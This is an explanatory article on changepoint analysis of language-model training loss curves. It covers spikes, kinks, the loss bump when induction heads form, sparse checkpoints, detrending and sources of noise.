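# Changepoint analysis of aggregate training loss curves

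## Loss curves and the changes to look for in them

Changepoint analysis is the branch of statistics used to look for times when a series of measurements changes its behaviour. For a neural network in training, the obvious series is the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts as it learns. A sudden change in the loss may mean that something inside the network has changed too, such as a new mechanism forming, or it may mean only that the data got harder for a while.

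### What a loss curve records

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, and the loss measures how little of it went to the token that really came next. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which for a single prediction comes down to

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. If the right token had a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats. At 0.01 it is 4.61 nats, and at certainty it is zero. Going the other way, a loss of L nats corresponds to an even guess among e^L tokens. The small Llama-style model in *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics* (2026) began with an average loss of 8.36 nats, an even guess among about 4,250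 tokens. After four million tokens of text it was down to 2.80 nats, or about 16 tokens.

At each training step, the network processes a batch of text, the software logs the mean loss over all the tokens in the batch, and an algorithm called the optimizer makes one small adjustment to the network's weights. The logged mean is an *aggregate loss*, and plotting it against the step number gives the training loss curve. Batches range from thousands of tokens to millions. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used 262,144 tokens per batch in many of their experiments on small models. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, trained on 33.6 million tokens per step for 450,000 steps. Its curve therefore has 450,000 points, each the mean loss over 33.6 million tokens.

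Even these averages fluctuate. At one step of that run, the loss was 1.07, about 15 typical fluctuations above a baseline of 0.89, so a typical fluctuation was about 0.012 nats. If single-token losses were independent and had a standard deviation of about 2 nats, the mean of 33.6 million of them would have a standard deviation of only 2/√33,600,000, or about 0.0003 nats. Most of the fluctuation must therefore come from something the tokens in a batch share, most likely the mix of documents in that batch.

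One reason to keep training loss apart from *validation loss* is that each point of the training curve comes from a different batch, so two neighbouring points differ both because the network has changed and because the text has. For validation loss, engineers take a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and compute the loss on a fixed set of text that the network does not train on. The text no longer varies, but each point takes extra computation and the curve has far fewer points. The *K2-Horizon* team logged training loss at every step and usually kept a checkpoint for evaluation every 5,000 steps, or about 90 over the whole run.

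The training and validation loss curves can also behave differently. In the small Llama-style model, validation loss climbed back from 2.80 to 3.90 nats by the end of training. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* describes a small network learning to add numbers modulo 113. It memorises its training examples early, but its validation loss drops sharply only much later, when it starts to get unseen sums right. Researchers call this grokking. A detector run only on the training loss would have little to detect when the network generalises.

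Aggregate loss also differs from *per-token loss*, the prediction error on one particular token in its context, followed from checkpoint to checkpoint. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write the validation loss at training step t as the plain mean of N such curves:

L(t) = [ℓ₁(t) + ℓ₂(t) + … + ℓ_N(t)] / N.

The loss on a single token in their runs typically stayed on a high plateau, dropped sharply over a short interval, and then settled on a lower plateau. The mean loss was still smooth because different tokens' losses dropped at different times.

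### Shapes in the curve

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Change-Point Detection and Data Segmentation*, treat a series as signal plus noise, X_i = f_i + ε_i, where f_i is the underlying value at time i and ε_i is the random scatter around it. A *changepoint* is a time at which the statistical description of the signal or the noise changes. The table gives invented loss readings, in nats, at intervals of 100 steps. Only the last row includes noise.

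| Shape | Loss at successive readings |
|---|---|
| Steady decline, no change | 3.00, 2.98, 2.96, 2.94, 2.92, 2.90, 2.88 |
| Jump | 3.00, 2.98, 2.96, 2.84, 2.82, 2.80, 2.78 |
| Kink | 3.00, 2.98, 2.96, 2.94, 2.89, 2.84, 2.79 |
| Bump | 3.00, 2.90, 2.82, 2.80, 2.71, 2.67, 2.64 |
| Spike | 3.00, 2.98, 2.96, 3.40, 2.93, 2.90, 2.88 |
| Change in variance | 3.01, 2.97, 2.97, 2.99, 2.87, 2.95, 2.83 |

At a *jump*, the level of the loss shifts. The loss in the second row falls by 0.12 nats in one interval and then goes back to falling by 0.02 per interval. The loss can also jump up. When the *K2-Horizon* team switched their largest model to a new mixture of data, its average loss rose from 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps on the old mixture to 1.10 over the first 100 steps on the new one.

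At a *kink*, the slope changes but the level does not, so the change is hard to see at first. In the example, the decline steepens from 0.02 to 0.05 nats per interval at the fourth reading. One reading later, the curve is only 0.03 nats below where it would have been, and after two more, the gap is 0.09. Kinks can also turn a curve upward. Chen and colleagues describe runs that look healthy for most of training, but then the loss starts to climb and never recovers.

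A typical loss curve is convex, meaning that it falls fast at first and then ever more slowly, with each drop no larger than the one before. In a *bump*, the loss slows down too early and then falls faster again for a while. The successive drops in the bump row are 0.10, 0.08, 0.02, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.03, and the curve is not convex where the drop grows from 0.02 to 0.09. Despite the name, the loss need not rise at any point. The best-known bump accompanies the formation of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

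A *spike* is a brief rise that soon reverses. The *K2-Horizon* team counted a spike whenever the loss rose more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median, and considered it over once the loss had stayed less than two fluctuations above the median for three consecutive steps. Many spikes lasted only a few steps. The loss of 1.07 against 0.89 lasted a single step, and training continued unaffected. In a much longer episode, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and the team discarded that branch of the run. A spike in the average loss may depend on very few tokens. Chen and colleagues could suppress visible spikes by masking as little as 0.2% of the tokens, those with high loss, although the model then learned less well. A method designed to detect jumps will tend to register a spike as two jumps, one up and one down.

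The last row has the same underlying decline as the first, but the scatter around it grows from 0.01 to 0.05 nats. A *change in variance* can result merely from a change in batch size. If batches are random samples of the data, making them four times larger halves the sampling noise in their mean losses.

### A changed curve and a changed network

Either the loss curve or the network's computation can change without the other, though people often conflate the two kinds of change. A *structural change* is a change in what the network computes, such as the formation of a new circuit (a group of components that jointly carry out some function), whether or not it is visible in the loss.

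The jump from 0.88 to 1.10 is a clear case of the loss changing while the network hardly did. The new phase started from the old phase's weights, and the team raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from almost nothing over the first 1,000 steps, so the network can hardly have changed much in the first 100. The training text was different, and the team warns in its report that the two loss levels are not directly comparable. The optimizer can also disturb the curve. *COPUS* (2026), on changing the batch size during training, traces a set of spikes to a mismatch in the optimizer's settings. The learning rate goes up with the batch size, while the optimizer's running average of past gradients still reflects the old scale, so the adjustments are too large for a few steps. Because a batch of gibberish and the development of a fundamental new ability can both disturb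 the training loss, as the ICLR Blogposts piece points out, the curve alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Detecting the opposite case, in which a network changes while its loss curve looks undisturbed, requires an independent measurement of what the network has learned. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, on synthetic pictures generated from three known factors. At every saved checkpoint, Kakati measured how well a linear readout could recover the factors from those numbers. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readout got better, then abruptly worse, and never returned to its peak. The training loss kept trending downward throughout, with no clear sign of the abrupt change in the encoders. These encoders were small and had a different training objective from a language model's,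 and a factor that became harder to recover may still have been encoded.

Examples from language models are suggestive but harder to interpret. Partway through the later training of the 3.7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, its scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points, respectively, with no corresponding spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation. Such a brief drop could have come from how the model formatted its answers, so it is weak evidence of a structural change.

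| | The network's computation changes | The network's computation stays much the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The curve changes** | Induction heads form and the loss shows a bump | New data lift the loss from 0.88 to 1.10 in *K2-Horizon* |
| **The curve shows no change** | Encoders lose readable factors while the loss keeps falling, in the runs of Kakati | Ordinary training, in which the network sharpens predictions it can already make |

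The right-hand column is a matter of degree, since the weights move at every step. A changepoint method can only distinguish between the rows. Distinguishing between the columns takes other evidence, such as a test of one ability or an experiment that disables the suspected component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, calls the aggregate loss the crudest instrument for finding transitions and warns that an undisturbed curve, as in the bottom row, is not evidence that no transition took place.

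The aggregate loss curve is useful mostly because it requires no extra measurement. Every training run logs its loss at every step, whereas a test of a specific ability takes computation at each checkpoint, and somebody has to think of it first. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, call the usual practice top-down, meaning that researchers pick a concept or skill in advance and then look for sudden changes in it. This cannot turn up an ability that nobody thought to measure. Researchers often can't test for it later either, because teams delete most of their checkpoints to save space. The loss curve is still available at full resolution, and researchers can at least use a changepoint in it to decide which stretch of training to examine more closely.

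### Finished runs, live runs and the ways to be wrong

*Offline* analysis uses a complete curve. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) lists its three main goals as testing whether there was a change, locating it, and measuring how uncertain the location is. The analyst can use the data on both sides of a suspected change and take as long as necessary. *Online* detection happens while the run is still going. After each new point, the method must either raise an alarm or wait for more data. The *K2-Horizon* team did both with the same kind of record. During training, an automatic monitor read the latest losses every half hour and could send the run back to an earlier checkpoint. Afterwards, with the whole history, the team counted 154 spike episodes on the path that led to the finished flagship model.

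Either kind of analysis can produce a *false alarm*, a changepoint reported where none exists, or a *miss*, a real changepoint that the method does not report. Online analysis also has a *detection delay*, the number of steps between the change and the alarm. If the slope changes at step 40,000 and the alarm comes at step 40,150, the delay is 150 steps, which at 33.6 million tokens per step is about 5 billion tokens of training.

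*gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), a software package for online detection, measures false alarms by the probability that a detector ever raises an alarm when nothing changes, and by the average run length, which is the mean number of observations before a false alarm. A detector with an average run length of 10,000 steps that restarts after each alarm will produce about 45 false alarms in a training run of 450,000 steps. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but leads to more missed changes and longer delays. *CHASM* (2026), which presents another online detector, therefore judges speed by both the expected time to a false alarm, which should be long, and the expected detection delay, which should be short.

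All these terms refer to the curve. A detector that flags the jump from 0.88 to 1.10 has not raised a false alarm, even if the network itself had barely changed. Kakati ran three standard changepoint methods on the loss and ten other signals. Even the best combinations, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through a set amount of training data) of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines. They also raised alarms in some runs that had no decline. For anyone who wants to know whether the encoder is getting worse, the methods failed on the other 17 declines. But some of these may not be misses in the statistical sense, because the signal may not have contained a changepoint.

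## The loss bump when induction heads form

The formation of induction heads is the best-documented structural change visible in the aggregate loss. It happens within the first few billion tokens of a language model's training. Researchers know how the circuit works, so they can test for it directly and check whether it forms when the loss curve changes.

### A circuit of two attention heads

The models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The network holds a list of numbers at each token's position, and every layer updates that list. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes a *query* from the current position and a *key* from each position it can attend to. It then scores each of those positions by how well its key matches the query, and brings back a mixture of what the positions hold, weighted towards the highest scores.

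Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head makes "sat" a more likely next token, and it takes two heads in different layers to do this:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" now also holds a record that "cat" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "cat" that matches any position with "cat" recorded as its preceding token. The position of "sat" gets the highest score.
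3. The induction head copies "sat" from that position and raises its probability as the next token.

Ordinary one-layer transformers do not form induction heads, which makes them a natural comparison group. An induction head has to find a position by the token that came before it. A head's score for a position can depend only on the information already stored there and at the current position, and before any head has acted, no position stores information about the preceding token.

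The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur together in the training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore test for it by giving the model a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of it. They check whether, during the copy, a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely. A head's *prefix-matching score* is the average share of its attention that goes to that earlier token.

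### The transition in 34 models

Chris Olah, a researcher on that study at the AI company Anthropic, first noticed the bump in the loss of a two-layer model. The team then followed 34 transformers through training. Most were small, with one to six layers, and the team saved checkpoints of these small models every 50 steps over 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens. Six larger models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

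Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from earlier text by subtracting its average loss at the 500th token of a passage from its average loss at the 50th. They call the difference the in-context learning score. A score of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The score was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of the run. For the small models, the team puts the transition at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The final score was nearly the same for a two-layer model as for the 13-billion-parameter model.

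Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the aggregate loss fell more steeply than just before or after. This bump was the only non-convex feature of the loss curve that recurred across the models with more than one layer. The team describes it as the only place in training where the curve is not convex. Taken literally, that is slightly too strong, because one of the small models, with six layers, also had an unexplained loss spike, which is not convex either.

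Most abilities improve predictions on too few tokens to show up in the average loss over a batch. Copying from context does show up, because ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases. The rise in the score gives a rough idea of how much the aggregate loss fell. If the loss at the 50th token had stayed the same and the loss at most later tokens had fallen as much as at the 500th, the aggregate loss would have fallen by about 0.25 nats, roughly 20 times the typical step-to-step fluctuation in the *K2-Horizon* run.

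The bump is also a net effect, since some predictions got worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the loss on the last piece of "Dursleys" fell sharply during the transition, because the name had appeared before. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

### Other explanations for the bump

A scheduled change in the training settings or a stretch of unusual text could also bend a loss curve, and both are plausible here. All the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so an unusual stretch would have affected all their curves at once. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps the small models' window.

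The one-layer models are good evidence against both explanations. They were trained on the same text with the same schedule, but they formed no induction heads, gained little in-context learning and showed no bump. The transition also appeared in a set of small models that the team trained on a different dataset, made up only of internet books.

The same small models' loss curves also bend slightly at step 4,750, after about 5 billion tokens, but for a different reason. At that step, the team reduced the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step. The induction heads had formed well before, and the in-context learning score did not jump again. The bend can be attributed to the weight decay change because it appears at exactly that step in every small model, including those with one layer.

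So far this is all correlation. To intervene on the heads themselves, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer could do the work of two. In their "smeared key" models, each head replaces the key k_j at position j with a blend

s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_{j−1},

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. When s is close to 0, the key at "sat" is really the key of "cat", so a head can find "sat" by looking for "cat" and no longer needs a previous-token head. If induction heads cause the transition, it should now occur in a one-layer model and come earlier in a two-layer model. Both things happened. The team had an unmodified model as a control at each depth.

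The team also disabled attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times, and measured the effect. In small models built only from attention heads, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads. The results were less clear-cut for small models that also had MLPs, the components that process each position separately. The team did not run this test on the six larger models.

The team takes seriously the alternative that the models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general. This would make several new mechanisms possible at once, and induction heads would only be the easiest to measure. The one-layer smeared-key model is evidence against this as a full explanation, because it had no second layer to combine with. In a large model with thousands of heads, though, other combinations may well contribute to the bump.

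The team trained each of the 34 models only once, so the study cannot show how much the timing varies from run to run. The larger models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, mostly at power-of-two steps. For the four smallest of these, the checkpoints were at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell between 2.5 and 5 billion. These checkpoints are enough to show that the heads and the in-context learning score changed over the same interval, but not how abrupt the change was or whether the loss had a bump. The team warns that the shapes of these curves are harder to judge.

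### Predicting when the heads will form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, worked out when induction heads should appear in a given run. They did not look for a bump in the loss. Instead, they applied a changepoint method to the prefix-matching score, which has a much clearer signal. For each model, they plotted the best score of any head against training time and fitted three connected straight lines, one for the early stretch near zero, one for the rise and one for the plateau. The join between the first two lines is the emergence point. (Fitting segments like these to a loss curve is harder, and a later section deals with it.)

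They trained small models with batches of 4 to 512 text sequences and context sizes of 4 to 2,048 tokens, the context size being the length of each sequence. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. They added six models from the public Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, which gave them 35 emergence points. These fit the formula

tokens at emergence = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

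where B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the context size. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts is 0.986. Model size made no detectable difference once the formula included B and C.

Take a run with B = 512 and C = 1,024:

- e^13.26 is about 574,000, 512^0.63 is about 50.9 and 1,024^0.38 is about 13.9.
- Their product is about 407 million tokens.
- Each step processes 512 × 1,024 = 524,288 tokens, so the heads should start to form at about step 776.

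Aoyama and colleagues trained this configuration with three random seeds, and the heads emerged at about step 813 on average. They had used one of those runs to fit the formula, so the agreement is not an independent test. Their cross-validation is a fairer test. They fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, and it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the held-out emergence points. Across six configurations with repeated seeds, the emergence step typically varied between seeds by roughly 2% to 16%, which single runs could not show.

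Doubling the batch size B makes induction heads form after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens. At a billion tokens, one run may therefore be well past the transition while another with a larger batch size has not reached it.

The formula is less reliable outside the settings it came from. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models with a context size of 8,192 and about a million tokens per step, or roughly 128 sequences. The formula then gives about 375 million tokens, well short of the reported 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap is due to definition, since the emergence point marks the start of the rise. Learning-rate warmup, which the formula has no term for, may explain more of it. Warmup lasted 1.5 billion tokens in these runs but only about 10 million in those of Aoyama and colleagues.

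The training text also affects how fast the prefix-matching score rises. When the researchers selected text with more repeated word pairs while keeping B and C fixed, the score rose faster, but the emergence point did not shift significantly. Because slower improvement bends the loss curve less, the bump may be hard to see in a model trained on text with little repetition, even if its induction heads emerge at the usual point in training.

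### How sparse readings hide the bump

Suppose the engineers in the worked example record the loss only every 1,000 steps. The heads start to form at about step 776, before the reading at step 1,000. The table uses invented losses for the same run to show what they would miss.

| Step | Loss, in nats | Drop since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.82 | |
| 600 | 5.60 | 5.22 |
| 700 | 5.52 | 0.08 |
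| 800 | 5.47 | 0.05 |
| 900 | 5.30 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.15 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 4.60 | 0.55 |

With readings every 100 steps, the bump is visible because the drop in loss between consecutive readings grows from 0.05 to 0.17. If the only readings are at steps 0, 1,000 and 2,000, the drops are 5.67 and 0.55, so the curve looks convex and no statistical method can recover the bump from those three readings.

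Stella Biderman of the open-source group EleutherAI, posting as BlancheMinerva, described a real case of late logging in *What do loss curves for LLMs look like?*. Biderman asked why the loss curve of the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX lacked the early bends that a well-known OpenAI plot showed just before 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Biderman had logged the first loss value at step 300, thinking this was early enough to catch anything interesting. By then the model had already processed 930 million tokens, at 3.1 million per step.

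Biderman suggested that induction heads might have caused the rapid early improvement but had not checked. The log may still cover the period when they formed. If they formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as in the larger Anthropic models, that would have been at about steps 800 to 1,600, after logging began.

A complete loss log helps find the bump only if someone examines the beginning. The *K2-Horizon* team had a complete log, but its graph comparing four models measures progress from the end of a 3,000-step warm-up. By then, the largest model had processed about 100 billion tokens. A transition between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens would have been over by step 150.

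Teams also keep few checkpoints, and without ones from the right period, nobody can check whether a bump in the loss log coincided with induction heads forming. Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia because they knew of no other public model family with early enough checkpoints. The OLMo models have one every 1,000 steps, but they point out that by the first checkpoint the model has already trained on 4 billion tokens and has probably passed the transition.

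*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) notes that Pythia's checkpoints fall at powers of two up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps, leaving a gap between steps 256 and 512. For Pythia's settings, B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula predicts that the rise starts at about step 390, inside that gap.

The choice of checkpoints can greatly shift the apparent date of induction head formation. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Xu followed the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model through widely spaced checkpoints and measured how much more attention each head gave to the correct position than an even spread would. The strongest induction head in the finished model scored 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at the next checkpoint, step 3,000, so Xu dates the circuit to about 6 billion tokens. But in a separate check at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, Xu found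 a head that already scored 125, well above the threshold of 50 for an induction head. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), which follows two smaller Pythia models through 22 checkpoints, puts the sharp formation at 1 to 4 billion tokens.

| Models | Early checkpoints | Transition, in tokens | Checkpoints inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models of Olsson and colleagues | Every 50 steps | 1 to 3 billion | About 40 |
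| Their larger models, up to 16 layers | At powers of two | 2.5 to 5 billion | 1 |
| Pythia, 160 and 410 million parameters | Steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000 | 1 to 4 billion | 2 |
| OLMoE, 7 billion parameters | First at step 5,000 | Before 20 billion | 0 |

Researchers may have to retrain a model to study the transition properly. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained the smallest Pythia model (14 million parameters) and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps.

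### Whether the bump appears in other models

Other researchers have found induction heads many times, including two who added comments to the original paper. Adam Scherlis reported that the heads formed reliably in two-layer models at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in public models that were already trained. Neither comment mentions a bump in the loss.

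The link between induction heads and the loss is clearest in artificial tasks that a model can solve only by using its context. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer had to label an item after seeing two labelled examples. Its loss first settled at ln 2 (0.69 nats), the loss from guessing between the two labels in its context, then dropped suddenly to almost zero as the induction circuit formed.

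*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a similar task to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which together make up an induction head. The loss fell as those three grew. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the three grew and the loss fell slightly sooner. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes another rapid transition, in transformers trained on random sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. These models first gave every symbol the same probability, then based their predictions on how often each symbol had appeared in the context, and finally switched to basing them on which symbols tended to follow which.

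These experiments are strong evidence that forming an induction head can make the loss fall abruptly. But nearly all the loss in such tasks depends on that one skill, so a sharp drop is much easier to see than in ordinary text, where the model is improving at many other things at the same time.

For language models trained on ordinary text, the evidence for a bump in the aggregate loss still comes mainly from the 34 models in the original study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) relies on that study for both the timing and the bump. Xu, like Aoyama and colleagues, measured the heads but did not analyse the shape of the loss curve. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, saw previous-token heads and then induction heads form in a two-layer language model, but they divided its training into stages with a different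 measure, covered in a later section. These studies neither confirm that the bump is general nor provide a clear counterexample, in which the heads form and a finely sampled loss curve has no bump.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) comes closest to testing the reverse case. In ordinary training, prefix matching jumped suddenly. The researchers then trained a model without counting the loss on tokens it could have predicted by copying, which suppressed induction heads. The abrupt transition disappeared, but the model still learned to use its context in more abstract ways. A run with no bump can therefore still produce a model that learns from context.

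The heads also keep changing after they first form. In the three models Xu followed, only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads initially gave the correct position more than 150 times the attention it would get from an even spread. By the end, one gave it 3 times as much as an even spread would, and the other gave it no more than an even spread would. In the Anthropic models, the in-context learning score stayed flat after the transition, so this turnover could continue for most of a run without changing the score.

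## Preparing the curve: axis, trend and noise

The induction-head bump is visible in a finely sampled curve, but many changes are small relative to the noise, and finding them takes a statistical test. Before running one, an analyst has to choose a loss, a time axis, a trend to subtract and a model of the noise. A poor choice can produce a false changepoint or hide a real one.

### Which loss to use

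The training loss, logged at every step, is the natural series to start with, and on fresh text it closely tracks the validation loss. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman et al., 2024) found that the smoothed training loss matched the validation loss to roughly within the validation loss's sampling error. The levels can still differ, so splicing the two into one series would create a jump. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025) reports that the same learning rate and batch size minimized both losses, but the minimum was 2.279 for training and 2.038 for validation.

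Training loss and held-out loss can also diverge late in a run. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on 234 tokens per parameter. Towards the end, the larger models' training loss fell faster than expected, while their loss on held-out text followed the expected curve. A changepoint that appears only in the training loss may therefore reflect an improvement that does not carry over to new text.

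The logged loss is also worth checking for added penalty terms. Porian and colleagues trained with a small stabilising penalty, the z-loss, but left it out of the losses they recorded. If a log includes such a term, changing the penalty's weight during training will look like a jump in the loss.

### How the axis can make a kink

Steps and tokens are interchangeable only while the batch size is constant. Suppose the batch size doubles at step 50,000 and the loss keeps falling at the same rate per token. The curve becomes twice as steep at that point when plotted against steps, but has no kink when plotted against tokens.

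Logarithmic axes are popular for loss curves because they spread out the early part of training, but they can bend a curve too. A common description of a smooth loss curve is

L(t) = E + A·t^(−α),

where t is the step, E is the *irreducible loss* that the curve approaches but never reaches, and A and α set the size and speed of the decline. Its slope on ordinary axes is

dL/dt = −αA·t^(−α−1) = −α(L − E)/t.

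On log-log axes, the slope is the relative change in L divided by the relative change in t:

d ln L / d ln t = (t/L) × dL/dt = −α(L − E)/L.

This slope depends on L, so it changes throughout training even though the formula contains no event. The table uses E = 2 and α = 0.3, with A chosen so that the loss is 6 nats at step 1,000.

| Step | Loss, in nats | Nats per 1,000 steps | Slope of ln L against ln t | Slope of ln(L − E) against ln t |
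|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.00 | −1.2 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| 10,000 | 4.00 | −0.060 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| 100,000 | 3.00 | −0.0030 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

Anyone who fits two straight lines to ln L will find a "kink" somewhere in the middle. Only the last column is constant, because subtracting E before taking the log turns the curve into a straight line. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for an abrupt slowdown on log-log axes and fits an irreducible loss along with the break.

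A real kink remains when the axis changes. Switching to any of these smooth scales multiplies the slopes just before and just after the kink by the same factor. If a decline steepens from 0.02 to 0.05 nats per 100 steps, the slope just after the kink is therefore 2.5 times the slope just before it on every scale. The slope in the table, by contrast, halves only over a hundredfold increase in steps. In noisy data, however, a sharp corner can be hard to tell from a gradual bend.

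### Subtracting the trend

The line in the last column is straight only if E is right, and E can't be read off the curve because training stops well before the loss reaches it. Suppose an analyst sets E to 2.2 and picks A and α so that the fitted curve passes through the true losses at steps 1,000 and 100,000. At step 10,000 the fit is too low by 0.056 nats, nearly five times the typical fluctuation of 0.012 nats in the *K2-Horizon* run. The residuals (observed losses minus the fitted trend) then form a slow arch, and a method that detects kinks may well place one near the top of it.

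Borrowing E from a scaling law for a whole family of models doesn't solve this. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss as a constant plus two terms, one that shrinks with training time and one that shrinks with model size. The size term is fixed within a single run, so the loss levels off above the family's constant.

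It is safer to estimate E from the run itself and carry its uncertainty into the changepoint test. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) refitted their scaling laws to 1,000 random resamplings of their runs to see how much the parameters varied. An analyst with one curve can do something similar by resampling blocks of residuals, refitting the trend and repeating the changepoint test each time. A kink that appears for only some plausible values of E is weak evidence of a change.

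The formula with a single power law also assumes a constant learning rate. Noise in the batches keeps the weights jittering, which adds to the loss, and this extra loss is roughly proportional to the learning rate. When the rate comes down, the jitter shrinks and the loss drops. Using this idea, Qiu and colleagues predicted the curves of small transformers under several schedules from runs with a constant rate, with one fitted constant for all of them. Bergsma and colleagues put the learning rate directly into the trend. Leaving out two small constants, their formula is

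x^(−m) + b·η(x)^q,

where x is the fraction of training completed, η(x) is the learning rate at that point, and m, b and q are numbers to fit. They divide the result by its final value, so that it describes the shape of a curve and not its level.

More flexible trends, such as splines or short rolling averages, are risky because they can follow the change and remove it from the residuals. Another run can serve as the trend instead. Bergsma and colleagues found that loss curves from models of different sizes nearly coincided after each was divided by its final value, provided the runs had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter, and the same rate at which weight decay reduced the influence of old updates on the weights. For an unfinished run, they chose the divisor that best aligned the curves between 25% and 50% of training.

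This helped when their 1.8-billion-parameter run went wrong. The problem became visible in the smoothed training loss only after 90% of training, but a comparison with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had started to diverge at about 60%, just when the job had restarted on a new allocation of hardware. The cause was a numerical fault in the code that computed the loss, which occurred only when the software split batches into pieces of certain sizes. After the fix, the restarted run followed the reference closely.

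However, comparing against a reference run cannot reveal a change that both networks go through at the same fraction of training, because the change cancels out.

### Where the noise comes from

The first source of noise is that each batch contains different text, and some text is harder to predict. If the data is well shuffled, this *sampling noise* is nearly independent from step to step. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the size of the noise depends more on the number of sequences in a batch than on the number of tokens.

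Ajroldi and colleagues measured a sampling error of 0.00063 nats in the mean loss over 204,800 validation sequences, for a model with about 50 million parameters. This implies a spread of about 0.29 nats between sequences, and so a sampling noise of about 0.036 nats for a batch of 64. That is roughly nine times what the earlier calculation for independent tokens would give.

The second source is random movement in the weights. Each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and the next step starts from wherever they ended up, so the effect on the loss lasts for many steps. Qiu and colleagues found indirect evidence of this when they trained models with several random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. While the learning rate was decaying, the curves differed much less between seeds after each was divided by its own final loss. This happens only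 if a run whose loss is above average at one point tends to still be above average at the end.

How long the effect lasts depends on the curvature of the loss. For a network in a bowl-shaped valley, *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise* (2023) derives a correlation that decays exponentially, quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. A real network has many directions of both kinds, so a single decay rate is only an approximation. According to *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), when a network trains repeatedly on the same examples, the random pushes sum to zero over each full pass, so a push one way tends to bring a compensating push later.

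Few papers report the autocorrelation of the loss in real pretraining runs, but several teams have measured how much the loss varies between seeds. Ajroldi and colleagues and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared the final losses of repeated runs. Porian and colleagues measured how the variation changes over training, and *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared whole smoothed curves.

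| Source | What differed between runs | Variation, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues, 50 million parameters | Initial weights and data order | 0.0027 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, 300 million parameters | Both | 0.0082 |
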